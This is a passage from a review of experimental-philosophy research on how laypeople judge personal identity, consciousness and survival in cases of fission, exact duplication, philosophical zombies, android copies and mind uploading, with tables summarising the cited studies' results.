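The men who leave Derek's machine are exact copies, so neither has a better claim to be the original. Woike and colleagues gave the two continuers different parts of the original person, which let them measure the weights in Nozick's theory. Across two studies, 1,525 Americans imagined that an accident in hyperspace would split them into person A and person B. Each of five features went to either A or B: body and appearance, personality and psychology, memory and knowledge, friends, and possessions. The other person received that feature from a randomly chosen stranger of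 the same age and gender. Each participant saw one of the 32 possible divisions.

In the first study, 704 participants divided $100,000 of insurance money between A and B before the split. They gave more to whoever would have their memories or personality, and the two features had about equal effects. The body, friends and possessions had no detectable effect.

The most common choice was to split the money equally. This could mean that participants identified with both continuers, but they might also just have wanted to be fair to two strangers in trouble. Woike and colleagues mention an analysis of 83 economic experiments in which over a quarter of non-students gave half of their money to someone else. An equal split would also fit Parfit's theory, on which people should care about both continuers even though neither is the original.

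The second study removed this option. Its 821 participants had to choose one continuer to receive an inheritance that nobody could divide or sell.

| Feature | How much having it multiplied the odds of inheriting |
|---|---|
| Memory and knowledge | 9.5 |
| Personality and psychology | 3.7 |
| Body and appearance | 1.6 |
| Friends | 1.4 |
| Possessions | 1.2 (not significant) |

These figures imply that a continuer with only the original's memories would inherit about 47 per cent of the time, even against a rival who had the personality, body, friends and possessions. Participants' ratings of each feature's importance followed roughly the same order. They agreed that memory and psychology mattered most but differed on whether their bodies or friends mattered, which modestly supports Nozick's idea that people weight these features differently.

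The answers fit Nozick's theory in another way. Participants found the choice of heir harder when the memories went to one continuer and the personality to the other. When the features were divided three to two, the closest this story comes to a tie, they were also more inclined to agree that they would no longer exist. But some participants said that they would be both continuers where Nozick says that neither is the original.

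Woike and colleagues describe the people who took this view in the first study as "not most, but still numerous". On average, participants disagreed that they would be two people after the accident, though some in the first study strongly agreed. Agreement was higher when memory and personality went to different continuers.

Some participants who agreed may have thought that two new people would take their place, rather than that they would live on as both A and B. In the second study, people who agreed more with "You are two people after the incident" also tended to agree more with "You do not exist after the incident" (a correlation of 0.26) and slightly less with "You have survived the incident" (−0.15). The story may have encouraged this reading, since participants read that "two people" would leave hyperspace and that they themselves would no longer exist in their present state.

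### What people mean by "the same"

Participants could agree that the same person fetched the shirt and the trousers while believing that two men did it, if they took "the same person" to mean someone exactly alike. The two men look the same, think the same thoughts and want to wear the same outfit. Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) report in *The moral self and moral duties* that the psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom have made a similar criticism of research on how moral change affects identity.

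*One—But Not the Same* gives good evidence for this criticism. In its first experiment, people read about Phineas, a railway worker whose character changes after an iron spike goes through his head. They were more inclined to call him a different person when he became cruel than when he became kind. But when asked how many people were in the story, 92 per cent of readers of one version and 93 per cent of readers of the other counted one. In the second experiment, people were less willing to say that a brain patient was "still Jim" if he had lost his memory or his conscience. Again, the great majority counted one person and agreed that the patient was born where Jim was born. So even when a question uses a proper name, people may not be thinking about numerical identity.

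The ambiguity leads people to call one individual different in the cases of Phineas and Jim, whereas in Derek's case it would lead them to call two individuals the same. Weaver and Turri could have tested this by asking how many men fetched the clothes. Someone who believes Derek was on both planets should say one, and someone who only thinks the men are exactly alike should say two.

Another test would be to run the experiment in Lithuanian, which distinguishes *tas pats*, the very same individual, from *toks pats*, the same in kind. Everett and colleagues report that when Renatas Berniūnas and Vilius Dranseika explained the contrast to Lithuanian participants, more of them agreed that someone who had lost his memories was still the same person. A version with two Dereks would show whether people would use *tas pats* for men on different planets.

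#### Evidence from copies that have an original

De Freitas and Rips asked people to imagine that scientists had made a perfect copy of them, with identical physical and psychological traits, while the original remained alive. When asked "who do you believe is you?", 87 per cent chose the original and only 13 per cent answered "both". This result is hard to explain if participants were judging only likeness, because anyone who took the question to mean "who is exactly like you?" should have answered "both".

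Other versions of the story suggest that the two candidates compete, as Nozick's theory implies. People chose the copy more often if the scientists killed the original, and more often still if the story described waking up in the copy's body. In another experiment, the scientists in the story killed the original and then revived it, and the share of people who identified with the copy alone fell from 32 to 16 per cent after the revival. But of those who had chosen the copy, more switched to "both" (41 per cent) than to the original (23 per cent), so people don't always choose only one candidate.

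De Freitas and Rips also suggest that, when the original has gone, participants may say "both" because they think each man would have been Derek if the other had not existed, and neither has the better claim. This would explain why the answer is common after a split and rare when the original is still there. On this reading, participants could answer "both" and still believe that only one person can really be Derek.

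#### Debts, duties and a wife

Some researchers avoid the word "same" by asking about practical matters. A debt belongs to whoever borrowed the money, however much that person has changed, so people's views about who owes it may show whom they take the borrower to be. In *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023) found that people thought a patient had changed more if she lost her conscience than if she forgot how to swim. But in both cases, about nine in ten said she still had to repay her bank loan. This supports the criticism that people often use "a different person" to mean someone who has changed.

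Protzko and colleagues then asked who should pay a fine, go to prison or sleep with a spouse after two people swapped brains. People's answers about these obligations correlated at about 0.45 with their answers about where the original person was. Neither reliably predicts the other, partly because people can divide a fine for practical reasons. Everett and colleagues asked which patient people had a duty to save or care for, and got mixed results from two similar studies. Duties are also an imperfect measure of beliefs about identity because people may feel they owe less to a relative who has become heartless, without doubting who he is.

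De Freitas and Rips used this method on fission. In their story, the two men visit the friend and the relative, then both return to Derek's house, where his wife is getting ready for bed. Asked who could get into bed with her, 57 per cent of another 131 participants answered "both persons", compared with the 62 per cent who had said that both were Derek.

De Freitas and Rips report this as a significant drop and take it as a sign that people are less willing to say "both" when they consider the consequences. But their test compares "both" with another possible answer, and the difference between the two percentages could easily be due to chance. More strikingly, most people still said "both" when the question was about a marriage and did not contain the word "same". This answers the charge of ambiguity better than anything in the original experiments, though "can" is also ambiguous, since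 it might mean that she would allow it or that nobody could tell the men apart.

#### Imagining both at once

In their last experiment, De Freitas and Rips asked people to imagine being at both houses themselves and to choose the picture that best matched what they imagined. Only 26 per cent chose two consciousnesses seeing the world at the same time. The others imagined a single consciousness that saw the houses side by side, flipped between them, or saw one scene on top of the other. Even so, they agreed on average that they existed at both houses. De Freitas and Rips conclude that people who say "both" do not really represent one person as two.

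The limits of imagination are weak evidence for this conclusion. Someone trying to imagine what two strangers in different cities were seeing would probably also flip between the two views or imagine a split screen, and that would not be evidence about whether the strangers were one person. De Freitas and Rips themselves allow that people may believe in something they cannot picture, such as a fourth dimension.

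### Why Derek's copies seem to fare better than a hamster's

Most people say that Derek reached both planets, but adults who read about Bert, the duplicate hamster, were on average undecided about whether he had the original's mental life. It seems strange that people would accept that a copy is the original more readily than that it has the original's memories.

Some of the difference comes from comparing a percentage with an average. Weaver and Turri also had people rate, from 1 to 6, their agreement that Derek's wife and mother hugged the same person who had just been on Earth. The hamster scale ran from 1 to 7, so the table converts both to a scale from 0 to 100.

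| What people rated | Original average | Converted |
|---|---|---|
| Both women hug Derek, after teleportation | 4.08 | 62 |
| Both women hug Derek, after the brain operation | 3.82 | 56 |
| Mental states of Bert, the duplicate hamster | 3.91 | 49 |
| Mental states of an unnamed duplicate hamster | 4.45 | 58 |
| Mental states of a duplicate human scientist | 4.92 | 65 |
| Mental states of a teleported hamster | 5.17 | 70 |

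The comparison is rough because the questions and scale labels differ, but people were not much surer about the two Dereks than about the duplicates' minds. Someone who leans slightly towards "both" counts fully towards the 70 per cent in Weaver and Turri's first experiment, but would give only a middling rating on a scale.

Whether the original is still there probably explains more. Derek's house is empty after he presses the button, while Jimmy is still in the first chamber when Bert appears in the second. In De Freitas and Rips's experiments, 13 per cent of people said "both" when the original was alive and 62 per cent did when he was gone, although those stories differed in other ways too. The hamster ratings also fit this explanation, since the gap between body and mind was about half as large when the machine destroyed Jimmy during the scan.

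The stories also give readers different reasons to believe that the mind was copied. After the brain operation, Derek's wife hears a familiar voice say "Dear, it's great to see you", and the doctors have already put his memories into both halves of his brain, whereas Bert does nothing. Derek has said where he wants to go, so his story reads as a journey, while Jimmy is the subject of a laboratory test. Anyone who thinks that Derek made both visits must choose an answer that uses his name twice, but the duplicate hamster gets a new name, which may have made him seem more like a different animal.

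No study here asked the same people both whether a copy has the original's memories and whether he is the original, so these findings don't explain how people could doubt the first and be confident of the second. Researchers could ask both questions about Derek's story, giving half of the participants a version in which he also remains on Earth. If the original's presence matters, those participants should give lower ratings of the copies' memories and be less likely to call the copies Derek.

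## Whether a copy is thought to be conscious, in flesh or in an android

Having a mind is different from having the original's mind. Someone who says that Bert, the duplicate hamster, doesn't remember Jimmy's sister may still think it would hurt Bert if a technician trod on his foot. A newborn baby has experiences without having anyone else's memories, and a duplicate could too. Forstmann and Burgmer asked about the original's mental states, such as Jimmy's fear of the intern, so low ratings don't show whether participants thought the duplicate was conscious.

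The experimental philosopher Justin Sytsma has asked about consciousness more directly, in one study with Eugen Fischer and another with Melissa Snater. The study with Fischer, on exact physical duplicates, tests a well-known argument against physicalism.

### The zombie argument

In philosophy, a zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a human being that has no conscious experience. It doesn't shuffle or eat people. A zombie duplicate of Ruth would back away from dogs and talk fondly about her grandmother's kitchen, just as Ruth does, but it would feel neither fear nor fondness. Chalmers, the argument's best-known defender, reasons from the mere idea of such a being, in three steps:

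1. Zombies are conceivable, which means that we can coherently imagine a being that matches a human in every physical respect and has no experience.
2. Whatever is conceivable in this way is logically possible, even if the laws of nature prevent it from ever happening.
3. If zombies are logically possible, the physical facts about Ruth do not guarantee that she is conscious, so her consciousness is something over and above those facts, and physicalism is false.

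The last step works because physicalists hold that consciousness is itself physical, not just that brains produce it. Someone who thinks a law of nature connects brains with experience can accept that zombies are logically possible and still expect every duplicate anyone actually builds to be conscious.

Some critics deny that anyone can conceive of a zombie. Daniel Dennett thought that philosophers who claim to do so imagine something that breaks their own definition. Others deny that conceivability is a guide to possibility. Cortesi's *The Conceivability Wars* discusses a less common reply based on "shombies", physical duplicates of us that are conscious just as we are. If the conceivability of shombies counts against dualism as much as the conceivability of zombies counts against physicalism, the two arguments end in a stalemate. In the first PhilPapers survey, about 60 per cent of professional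 philosophers thought zombies were conceivable, and 16 per cent thought they were not.

### Zombies and duplicates

Fischer and Sytsma (2021), in *Zombie Intuitions*, suspected that the word "zombie" makes philosophical zombies seem easier to conceive of than they are. In a random sample of American English, over 80 per cent of uses of the word referred to the monsters in films, which people associate with rotting bodies, lifeless faces and a lack of conscious experience. Readers of the philosophical argument have to disregard the rotting body but keep the lack of experience. Fischer and Sytsma think people can't fully separate the two, because features that usually go together reinforce one another in memory. In what they call linguistic salience bias, a word's most common meaning keeps influencing readers even after the context has ruled it out.

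Asking people directly whether zombies are conceivable did not work. In a preliminary study, people who called a zombie scenario conceivable were not noticeably less likely to call it contradictory, and about a quarter had no opinion on either point. Fischer and Sytsma therefore adapted a test Chalmers proposed, in which someone imagines a situation, supposes it is real, and considers what would be true in it.

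The researchers recruited native English speakers who had grown up in North America, using Google adverts for a free personality test. Participants read about future scientists who scan a person's body and brain and build an exact copy, molecule by molecule. The copy behaves just like the original, but "all is dark inside". One version of the text used the word "duplicate" for the copy and the other used "zombie". Participants then rated statements about the copy from 1 ("totally disagree") to 7 ("totally agree"). They also had to recall, without the story in front of them, that the copy had the same brain as the original and behaved the same way. These checks and a test of attention cut the sample from 638 people to 247.

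People who read about a duplicate tended to think it was conscious, while those who read about a zombie were neutral on average, a difference of half a standard deviation. Fischer and Sytsma then looked only at the 188 people who agreed that the copy matched the original in body and behaviour. Any of them who also denied that it was conscious had, in effect, imagined a philosophical zombie.

| Statement about the copy | Disagreed when it was a "zombie" (93 people) | Disagreed when it was a "duplicate" (95 people) |
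|---|---|---|
| It could have conscious experiences | 32.3% | 20.0% |
| It would have an inner mental life, with feelings and emotions | 39.8% | 20.0% |
| It would be sentient and experience its surroundings | 31.2% | 15.8% |
| There is something it would feel like to be it | 31.2% | 22.1% |

The evidence for an effect is strongest for inner mental life and sentience. The difference for conscious experiences is significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about .08. The last statement is a version of the phrase philosophers use to explain phenomenal consciousness, but it seems to have puzzled people, and many rated it neutral.

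Fischer and Sytsma attribute up to half of the apparent conceivability of zombies to the word "zombie", and conclude that most laypeople cannot conceive of zombies when the wording is neutral. They also consider whether the 15 to 20 per cent who could might have understood the question better than everyone else. Education made no difference to the answers, so they treat the minority as no more expert than the majority and give more weight to the majority's view.

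Only about a fifth of the people who accepted that a duplicate was exact denied that it was conscious, even though they had just read that all was dark inside. Not all the others were confident that it was conscious, since some gave neutral ratings. Still, doubts about whether a duplicate has any experience seem to be less common than the hamster studies might suggest.

### Whether anyone had imagined a zombie

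In the Brains Blog's *Symposium on Fischer & Sytsma's "Zombie Intuitions"*, several philosophers commented on the experiment. Chalmers, in *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, finds the result unsurprising. A zombie is by definition not conscious, so he thinks one group was answering something close to "would a non-conscious duplicate be conscious?" and the other "would a duplicate be conscious?" He would answer "no" to the first and "yes, of course" to the second, because he expects any duplicate of him in a world like ours to be conscious. He argues that neither question is about whether a non-conscious duplicate is conceivable. He adds that philosophers had for years made similar arguments using labels such as "imitation man", which seemed no less effective.

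This is a strong objection to the claim about conceivability. A participant who thinks as Chalmers does would have been counted as unable to conceive of a zombie, even though Chalmers is the zombie argument's leading defender. It is less clear that the objection fully explains the effect of the word "zombie". Participants who read that word were also slightly more willing to accept a set of typical zombie features, including a rotting body and a lifeless face, both of which the definition of a philosophical zombie rules out. But the set also included feeling no joy, which fits Chalmers's explanation just as well.

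Liu, in *All is Dark Inside*, doubts that participants understood the crucial phrase "all dark inside". "Dark" can mean sinister, gloomy or mysterious, and nothing else in the story indicates that the sentence is about experience. When Chalmers used the phrase in 1996, he first said plainly that a zombie has no conscious experience. In one of Fischer and Sytsma's own preliminary studies, people thought that beings who were "all dark inside" did have experiences, perhaps because they took the phrase to mean full of bad thoughts. Participants in the main experiment may have read it the same way or ignored it. In either case, they would have inferred a normal mind from the duplicate's normal body and behaviour. Liu suggests saying instead, of the duplicate's mind, that "the lights are on but nobody is home", though she admits that people also say this of someone who is stupid or absent-minded.

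Fischer and Sytsma avoided saying outright that the duplicate lacked conscious experience, because participants asked whether it had any could then have repeated the answer without thinking about the rest of the story. They also cite a study in which Anthony Peressini asked students, in literal language, whether someone could be physically and behaviourally identical to them but have no inner experience. Only 12 per cent thought it possible. Liu replies that students may have meant that the laws of nature don't allow it, which is compatible with the zombie argument.

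In *Zombies, duplicates, and theories of consciousness*, Frankish, a physicalist, would be glad to see philosophers give up the word "zombie", but he thinks "duplicate" may bias people too. He distinguishes a bare duplicate, which has only the original's physical properties, from a rich duplicate, which also has whatever those properties normally bring with them. The zombie argument is about bare duplicates. To imagine one, we have to suppose that the laws of nature are different, as we would to imagine a duplicate of a fire that doesn't burn anything. Participants may instead have pictured a rich duplicate, since a real machine would presumably produce one.

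If Frankish is right, a dualist who thinks that brains produce consciousness would also say that the duplicate was conscious, so this answer is poor evidence that a person is a physicalist.

Fischer and Sytsma's reply, *The challenge and art of examining conceivability intuitions*, also deals with how to test claims of this kind, according to the Brains Blog. This is difficult because stating the lack of consciousness plainly invites participants to repeat it, but they may not follow a hint. The Brains Blog also presents the main defence of the original experiment. Most studies of this type show only that wording changes people's answers, which gives no reason to prefer one wording to another. Fischer and Sytsma explain why the answers change, and their explanation identifies the answers to "zombie" as the distorted ones. That defence answers a general worry about unstable intuitions, but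 not Liu's and Frankish's doubts about the answers to "duplicate".

### Pain and brain activity

Another way to find out whether people expect a copied brain to be conscious is to ask how they think consciousness relates to the brain. Chalmers calls explaining how and why physical processes give rise to experience the "hard problem", and has suggested that most reflective people in Western cultures today feel there is such a problem. Díaz's *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* tested this claim with four surveys on Mechanical Turk.

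In Study 1a, participants read that neuroscientists had linked every experience of pain to activity in one region of the brain, and that the exact location of the activity determined whether the pain was throbbing or stabbing. They also read a matching text about water and its chemical composition, H2O. They then rated the claims that brain activity fully explains the properties of pain and that the feeling of pain is just brain activity. Díaz's participants accepted such claims about pain and water to about the same extent, whereas the philosophers who originally compared the two had expected people to accept them about water and resist them about pain.

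Study 1b varied how much scientific evidence participants read, with one group reading none, and the answers hardly changed. In Study 2a, Díaz tried to encourage doubt by telling participants that pain is subjective, that brain activity is objective, and that the relation between them is still controversial.

| Study | People | Agreed that brain activity fully explains pain | Agreed that pain is just brain activity |
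|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, with scientific evidence | 58 | 81% | 79% |
| 1b, with varying amounts of evidence | 64 | 81% | 77% |
| 2a, described as controversial | 60 | 47% | 57% |

Study 2b, with 119 people, added two statements worded in the opposite direction, including one that the feeling of pain is different from brain activity. On a combined score, 41 per cent of participants leaned towards seeing a hard problem, 48 per cent away from it, and 11 per cent were exactly in the middle.

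Fischer and Sytsma cite this work as showing that no more than a quarter of people share the intuition. Studies 1a and 1b fit that claim. So do the written explanations in Study 2a, where about a quarter of all participants gave a reason to do with consciousness itself, although the people who classified these explanations often disagreed with one another. The ratings in Studies 2a and 2b don't fit the claim. People's willingness to equate pain with brain activity evidently depends a good deal on whether they have just read that the question is open.

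Díaz argues that most of the remaining doubts are about neuroscience. In Study 2b, people who thought that the research in the text was good, or nearly complete, were less likely to see a hard problem. The link could also run in the other direction, since someone who is sure that pain can't be brain activity may distrust research that seems to show it is. Díaz checked for this by measuring how much people attend to their inner lives, and found that it did not account for the link. But a person could agree with some of the statements in that measure, such as that examining one's feelings helps to solve personal problems, without ever having wondered what pain is.

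Anyone who thinks pain is just brain activity should expect an exact copy of a brain to be able to feel pain, but need not expect the same of a computer that simulates the brain.

### The same person in flesh and in an android

Sytsma and Snater (2021), in *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will*, compared the two kinds of copy. Their 886 participants, from over 100 countries, each imagined that scientists had scanned them and made a duplicate. For 404 of them, the duplicate was an exact physical copy, built molecule by molecule. The other 482 imagined an android that looks just like them and whose brain is a computer running a perfect simulation of their own. The android is in effect an upload with a body, which makes it a better test of attitudes to substrate than Forstmann and Burgmer's duplicated robot, a copy of something that most people thought had no mind.

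Participants rated 25 statements about the duplicate from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "neither agree nor disagree". The table gives some of the averages from Sytsma and Snater's *Supplemental Materials for "Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will"*. The last column shows whether each difference was still significant after correcting for the 25 comparisons, since some would probably look significant by chance.

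| The duplicate would... | Android | Physical duplicate | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| understand English | 5.81 | 5.46 | No |
| see colours | 5.61 | 5.66 | No |
| be conscious | 4.70 | 4.79 | No |
| have emotions | 4.40 | 4.79 | No |
| feel pain when injured | 4.25 | 4.88 | Yes |
| be alive | 4.47 | 4.96 | Yes |
| deserve human rights | 4.46 | 5.07 | Yes |
| have memories of past events | 4.78 | 4.39 | No |
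| dream when asleep | 3.98 | 4.41 | No |

On average, participants leaned towards agreeing with all 25 statements about both copies, except that they were neutral about whether the android would dream. Replacing flesh with computer hardware made almost no difference to whether they called the copy conscious. The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference from about 0.2 points in the android's favour to about 0.4 points in the physical duplicate's, so this pair of stories is unlikely to have a large effect.

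#### What "conscious" covers

Participants may have taken "conscious" to mean something other than phenomenal consciousness. Sytsma and Snater argue that people ordinarily use the word to mean awake, aware and in control of what one is doing. In their results, ratings of "conscious" grouped with ratings of self-awareness and free will, but not especially with ratings of pain or colour vision. Someone could therefore agree that the android is conscious, meaning that it is switched on and knows where it is, and have no view about whether it feels anything.

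Seeing colours and feeling pain are philosophers' standard examples of phenomenal consciousness, but participants treated them differently. They thought the android would see colours just as the physical duplicate would, but were less sure that it would feel pain. Díaz describes a similar result from an earlier study by Sytsma and Edouard Machery, in which laypeople generally agreed that a robot could see red but tended to deny that it could feel pain. Most philosophers denied both. Sytsma and Machery concluded that laypeople lack the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness. Their critics reply that "seeing red" can mean detecting red, which a camera can do. On that reading, high ratings for colour vision are weak evidence that people attribute experience to the android, and ratings for pain are better evidence.

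The lower rating for pain could also reflect doubts about the android's body rather than its mind. The scientists make its body look exactly like the original's from the outside, but participants were told nothing about its nerves. Even a perfect simulation of Ruth's brain would feel no pain in a foot that sent it no signals. Participants who wondered about the foot would probably still have assumed that the android's eyes worked. Doubts about whether the android is alive need not be about its mind either, since many people would say that only something made of living tissue is alive.

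Sytsma and Snater changed the brain and the body together, so we can't tell from their results which mattered. In 2010 Bryce Huebner compared human and computer brains in human and robot bodies, and repeating his design with copied people would help separate the two effects. If people doubted that a simulation of Ruth's brain could feel pain even in a flesh-and-blood body, their doubts would be about the computer. If they also doubted that an exact living copy of her brain could feel pain in an android, the body would be at least part of the reason.

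#### A sentence about souls

Another difference makes the two stories hard to compare. Participants who read about the physical duplicate also read that the scientists could scan only physical structure, so if a person had a non-physical soul or mind, the duplicate would not receive it. The android story had no such warning, and it described the simulation of the brain as "perfect" and the android as a duplicate of the person.

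The warning may have led people who believe in souls, or aren't sure about them, to give the physical duplicate lower ratings. A similar reminder might have made them doubt that the android had a soul, in which case a fairer comparison would have favoured the physical duplicate more strongly. The significant differences for pain, being alive and human rights appeared despite the warning, so they may be underestimates. The near-tie on consciousness is harder to trust. People may have been more willing to attribute consciousness to flesh than to a computer, but the warning could have cancelled this out by making them less willing to attribute it to the physical duplicate. Giving the warning to half of each group would show whether it affected the ratings.

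The android's higher rating for memories may have been chance, since the difference was not significant after the correction. If the difference was real, the warning might explain it too. Or people may think of memories as data, which computers copy all the time, much as children expected a copied camera to contain the original's photographs.

The physical duplicate's rating for memories, 4.39, was the lowest of all 25 ratings. It was 0.40 below the same participants' rating for being conscious, a gap that is unlikely to be chance. The warning can't easily explain this gap, since a missing soul or mind should count against consciousness at least as much as against memory. People seem to find it easier to believe that an exact copy has a mind than that it has the original's memories. The memory rating is also close to the 4.45 that Forstmann and Burgmer's participants gave the mental states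 of the unnamed duplicate hamster. But a physicalist like Nadia, who uses "remember" strictly, would answer in the same way.

#### Averages and disagreement

People's answers varied widely on whether an android copy would be conscious. The average rating for "conscious" was a little above the middle of the seven-point scale, but the standard deviation across the two stories was 2.01. It would have been exactly 2 if people had chosen each of the seven answers equally often. It would therefore be misleading to summarise these results by saying that people think an android copy would be conscious.

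Averages like these can come from two opposed groups. If 65 people out of 100 chose 6 ("agree moderately") and the other 35 chose 2 ("disagree moderately"), the average would be 4.6 and the standard deviation 1.9, which is fairly close to the actual figures, although nobody would be near neutral. The published numbers don't show that participants divided this way, but many people must have disagreed with the majority. The ratings for pain were even more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2.28. People largely agreed only about more practical abilities. The averages for understanding English and seeing colours were well above the midpoint, with standard deviations of about 1.8.

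Some of the spread may come from carelessness, because people who click at random produce an average near 4 and a standard deviation near 2. Only 41 per cent of those who took Sytsma and Snater's demanding attention test passed it. People who passed and people who failed gave mostly similar answers, so carelessness probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement. Those who passed did distinguish the two copies more sharply than the full results suggest, but mainly on questions where doubts about the android's body could explain the difference. Their averages for the android were 4.32 for pain and 4.18 for being alive, compared with 5.28 and 5.21 for the physical duplicate. For being conscious, the averages were 4.70 for the android and 5.02 for the duplicate, a difference that could be due to chance.

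#### North America and elsewhere

Many of the adult studies of duplication have used American participants, so it matters whether people in other countries answer differently. Sytsma and Snater compared the 118 participants born in North America with the 768 born elsewhere. The North Americans gave higher ratings to nearly everything, and the differences were clearest for the android.

| The android would... | Born in North America | Born elsewhere |
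|---|---|---|
| make choices | 5.69 | 4.78 |
| have a personality | 5.70 | 4.70 |
| understand English | 6.32 | 5.71 |
| be conscious | 5.09 | 4.62 |

The differences for choices, personality and English remained significant after a strict correction for all of Sytsma and Snater's demographic comparisons, but the difference for being conscious did not. For the physical duplicate, no difference between North America and elsewhere was significant after correction. Judging from the published statistics, though, only about 40 North Americans read that story, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

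The study was in English, but most participants were not native speakers. Language doesn't seem to explain the android results, since native and non-native speakers gave the android similar ratings. It may have affected the results for the physical duplicate, to which native speakers attributed emotions more readily (5.27 against 4.56). The sample is also not representative of any country, since the participants, whose average age was 25, had all clicked on an English advert for a personality test.

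A sample of Americans may therefore overstate how willing people in general are to attribute a mental life to an android copy. It may be a better guide to how much people think a copy's material matters for consciousness, since North Americans rated the physical duplicate 0.09 points higher than the android on being conscious, and everyone else rated it 0.13 points higher.

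## Mind uploading: survival, willingness and moral approval

Suppose Ruth is dying and arranges to have her brain uploaded, which will destroy it. Her sister might expect Ruth to wake up in the computer but still think it immoral to cheat death. Or her sister might believe that uploading is safe and morally acceptable but refuse it for herself because she would hate to live without a body.

Belief in survival, willingness to upload and moral approval therefore need not go together. Psychologists have studied approval the most and sometimes draw conclusions from it about the other two.

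### Whether the upload is the person

Lance Rips and his colleagues tested a case close to uploading. As Tierney and colleagues describe the experiment, participants read that Jack's brain was now inside a robot, either with or without his memories. Participants tended to say that the robot was still Jack only if the memories remained.

The experiment is part of the research on how people keep track of individuals. In *Individuals and Their Concepts*, Blok, Newman and Rips point out that psychologists who study concepts nearly always study categories, such as teapots or turnips, although people also form concepts of particular friends, pets and works of art. Strohminger (2014) cites this work as evidence that adults think a person's identity comes from the mind and that the mind does not depend on the body.

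The robot experiment suggests that people can recognise Jack in a metal body, but that his living brain isn't enough for them to do so without his memories. But the robot has Jack's own brain, which an upload would lack, so someone could accept the robot as Jack and still say that a computer running a copy of his brain was only a copy.

Brain and mind are hard to separate in such cases because adults have learned that the mind depends on the brain. Strohminger describes research in which children began to think that a brain transplant changes who someone is only after they had learned that the brain is the seat of the mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett remarked that the brain is the only organ it is better to donate than to receive. People who agree with him may be judging identity by the brain, the mind, or both.

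The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers about uploading, described as the replacement of a brain by a digital emulation. A little over half of those who answered chose death and a little over a quarter chose survival, whereas opinion on the teleporter was much closer to an even split. Anyone who doubts that a computer can be conscious has a reason to think uploading kills that doesn't apply to teleportation, since a teleported traveller gets a new biological brain. The survey didn't specify how quickly the emulation replaces the brain, which matters to some philosophers.

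#### Nathan and Simon

The most direct evidence about laypeople comes from Angela Thornton, a researcher at the University of Nottingham. *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024) describes a website she created to tell the stories of two uploaded men. Nathan, from the television comedy *Upload*, dies after a car accident and lives on as an avatar in a virtual world. Simon, from the video game *Soma*, has his brain scanned in 2015 and begins his life as an upload in 2104. Thornton recruited 128 participants through the survey platform Prolific, and they spent an average of 71 minutes watching clips and answering questions.

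Most participants wanted to survive only as an original, but 28 per cent would also accept surviving as a copy. Most were noticeably concerned that an upload would not truly be them. Thornton also borrowed three questions that Simon has to answer in the game. Unlike Simon, most participants were troubled by the idea of no longer being strictly human. Only a minority shared his view that the new existence would be a direct continuation of the old one, and the most popular answer was that life as an upload would be a new chapter.

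A new chapter usually has the same main character, so this answer seems to imply survival, but Thornton and colleagues admit that it is ambiguous. Participants also commonly said they would feel they had lost themselves, which could mean either that they would no longer exist or that they would exist but feel wretched. Most nevertheless thought the new existence would be worth living.

The clips may have influenced these answers. Before the question about originals and copies, participants watched Simon discover that he was the copy left behind while another Simon escaped into space, and heard him say that the copies are "not us". This probably affected how they felt about being a copy, but Thornton had no control group that skipped the stories, so the size of the effect is unknown.

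### Whether people would choose it

After seeing the stories, 38 per cent of participants said they would upload if their body were dying, and many others were unsure. In an earlier online survey of 82 people, just over a quarter said they would upload and almost twice as many said they would not.

Thornton and colleagues conclude that the public has become significantly more favourable to uploading, but the evidence is weak. With samples this small, chance alone would produce a difference in willingness this large a little less than one time in ten. The two groups also differed. The earlier survey, *Mind uploading - freedom or slavery?*, took place in spring 2020 and drew mainly on people in the UK. The later participants came from Prolific, which recruits across many countries, and had just spent about an hour watching two likeable uploads. Where they came from or what they had watched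 may have made them more willing to upload, even if public opinion had not changed.

Participants' reasons are more informative than the trend. Thornton listed possible attractions and dangers of uploading, and each participant ranked the three most appealing and the three most worrying. An item received three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third.

| Most appealing | Points | Most worrying | Points |
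|---|---|---|---|
| Being there for loved ones after death | 165 | Mental abuse or torture | 95 |
| More happiness and well-being | 98 | Life would lose its meaning | 71 |
| No physical pain | 81 | Being just a copy or a clone | 66 |
| Continuing to learn and develop | 75 | Hacking or lack of privacy | 66 |

Worry about being a copy was common, but people had many other worries. Someone who feared that hackers would torture her, for example, might refuse to upload because she was sure she would survive and feel the torture.

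The most popular attraction, by contrast, could lead a person to choose uploading even if she believed the process would kill her. A mother who wants to be there for her children herself has to survive. But she might mainly want them to have someone who loves them and remembers their birthdays, and a perfect copy could do that. In Parfit's story, the Replica offers the dying man this sort of comfort by promising to look after his family.

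#### Bodies and endless lives

Few participants liked the idea of living as an avatar in a virtual world. Just over half wanted a physical body, and many of the rest said it would depend on the kind of body. A robot body had little appeal, even though nearly everyone approved in principle of using science and technology to develop physically and mentally. Thornton and colleagues suggest that researchers should also ask about organic and hybrid bodies. They also wonder whether people would mind being avatars if a virtual world could reproduce the sensations of a physical one.

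The wish for a body complicates any attempt to infer dualism from people's attitudes to uploading. Someone who thought of herself as purely a mind could still miss the taste of food, even though she might be expected not to care much where her mind was kept. She would then turn down Nathan's afterlife, as would someone who believed she was her body.

Participants also chose between living for ever and a fixed period of extra life whose length they could set. The fixed period was chosen by 41 per cent, while over a third preferred to live for ever and just under a quarter wanted neither. People who chose the fixed period liked having control over when they died, and many thought that immortality would be lonely or boring. Those who wanted to live for ever mostly said that they feared death or loved life. Some of those who wanted neither accepted death, including one who saw "a charm in becoming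 compost", and others thought that God had decided how long they should live.

People who are willing to upload themselves can also want strict rules. In her doctoral thesis, *Our futures in mind uploading*, Thornton (2024) reports that participants wanted regulation to prevent this kind of technology from widening the gap between privileged and disadvantaged people. Someone willing to upload could still think it wrong for a company to sell the procedure only to the rich.

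### Judging a scientist who uploads himself

A group led by the Finnish psychologist Michael Laakasuo has carried out the main studies of moral approval. Most use a story adapted from the roboticist Hans Moravec. A scientist injects himself with tiny machines, which enter his brain and replace his neurons one at a time. A computer receives a copy of what each neuron does. When the machines finish, they shut down, his body falls limp to the floor, and he then wakes up inside the computer.

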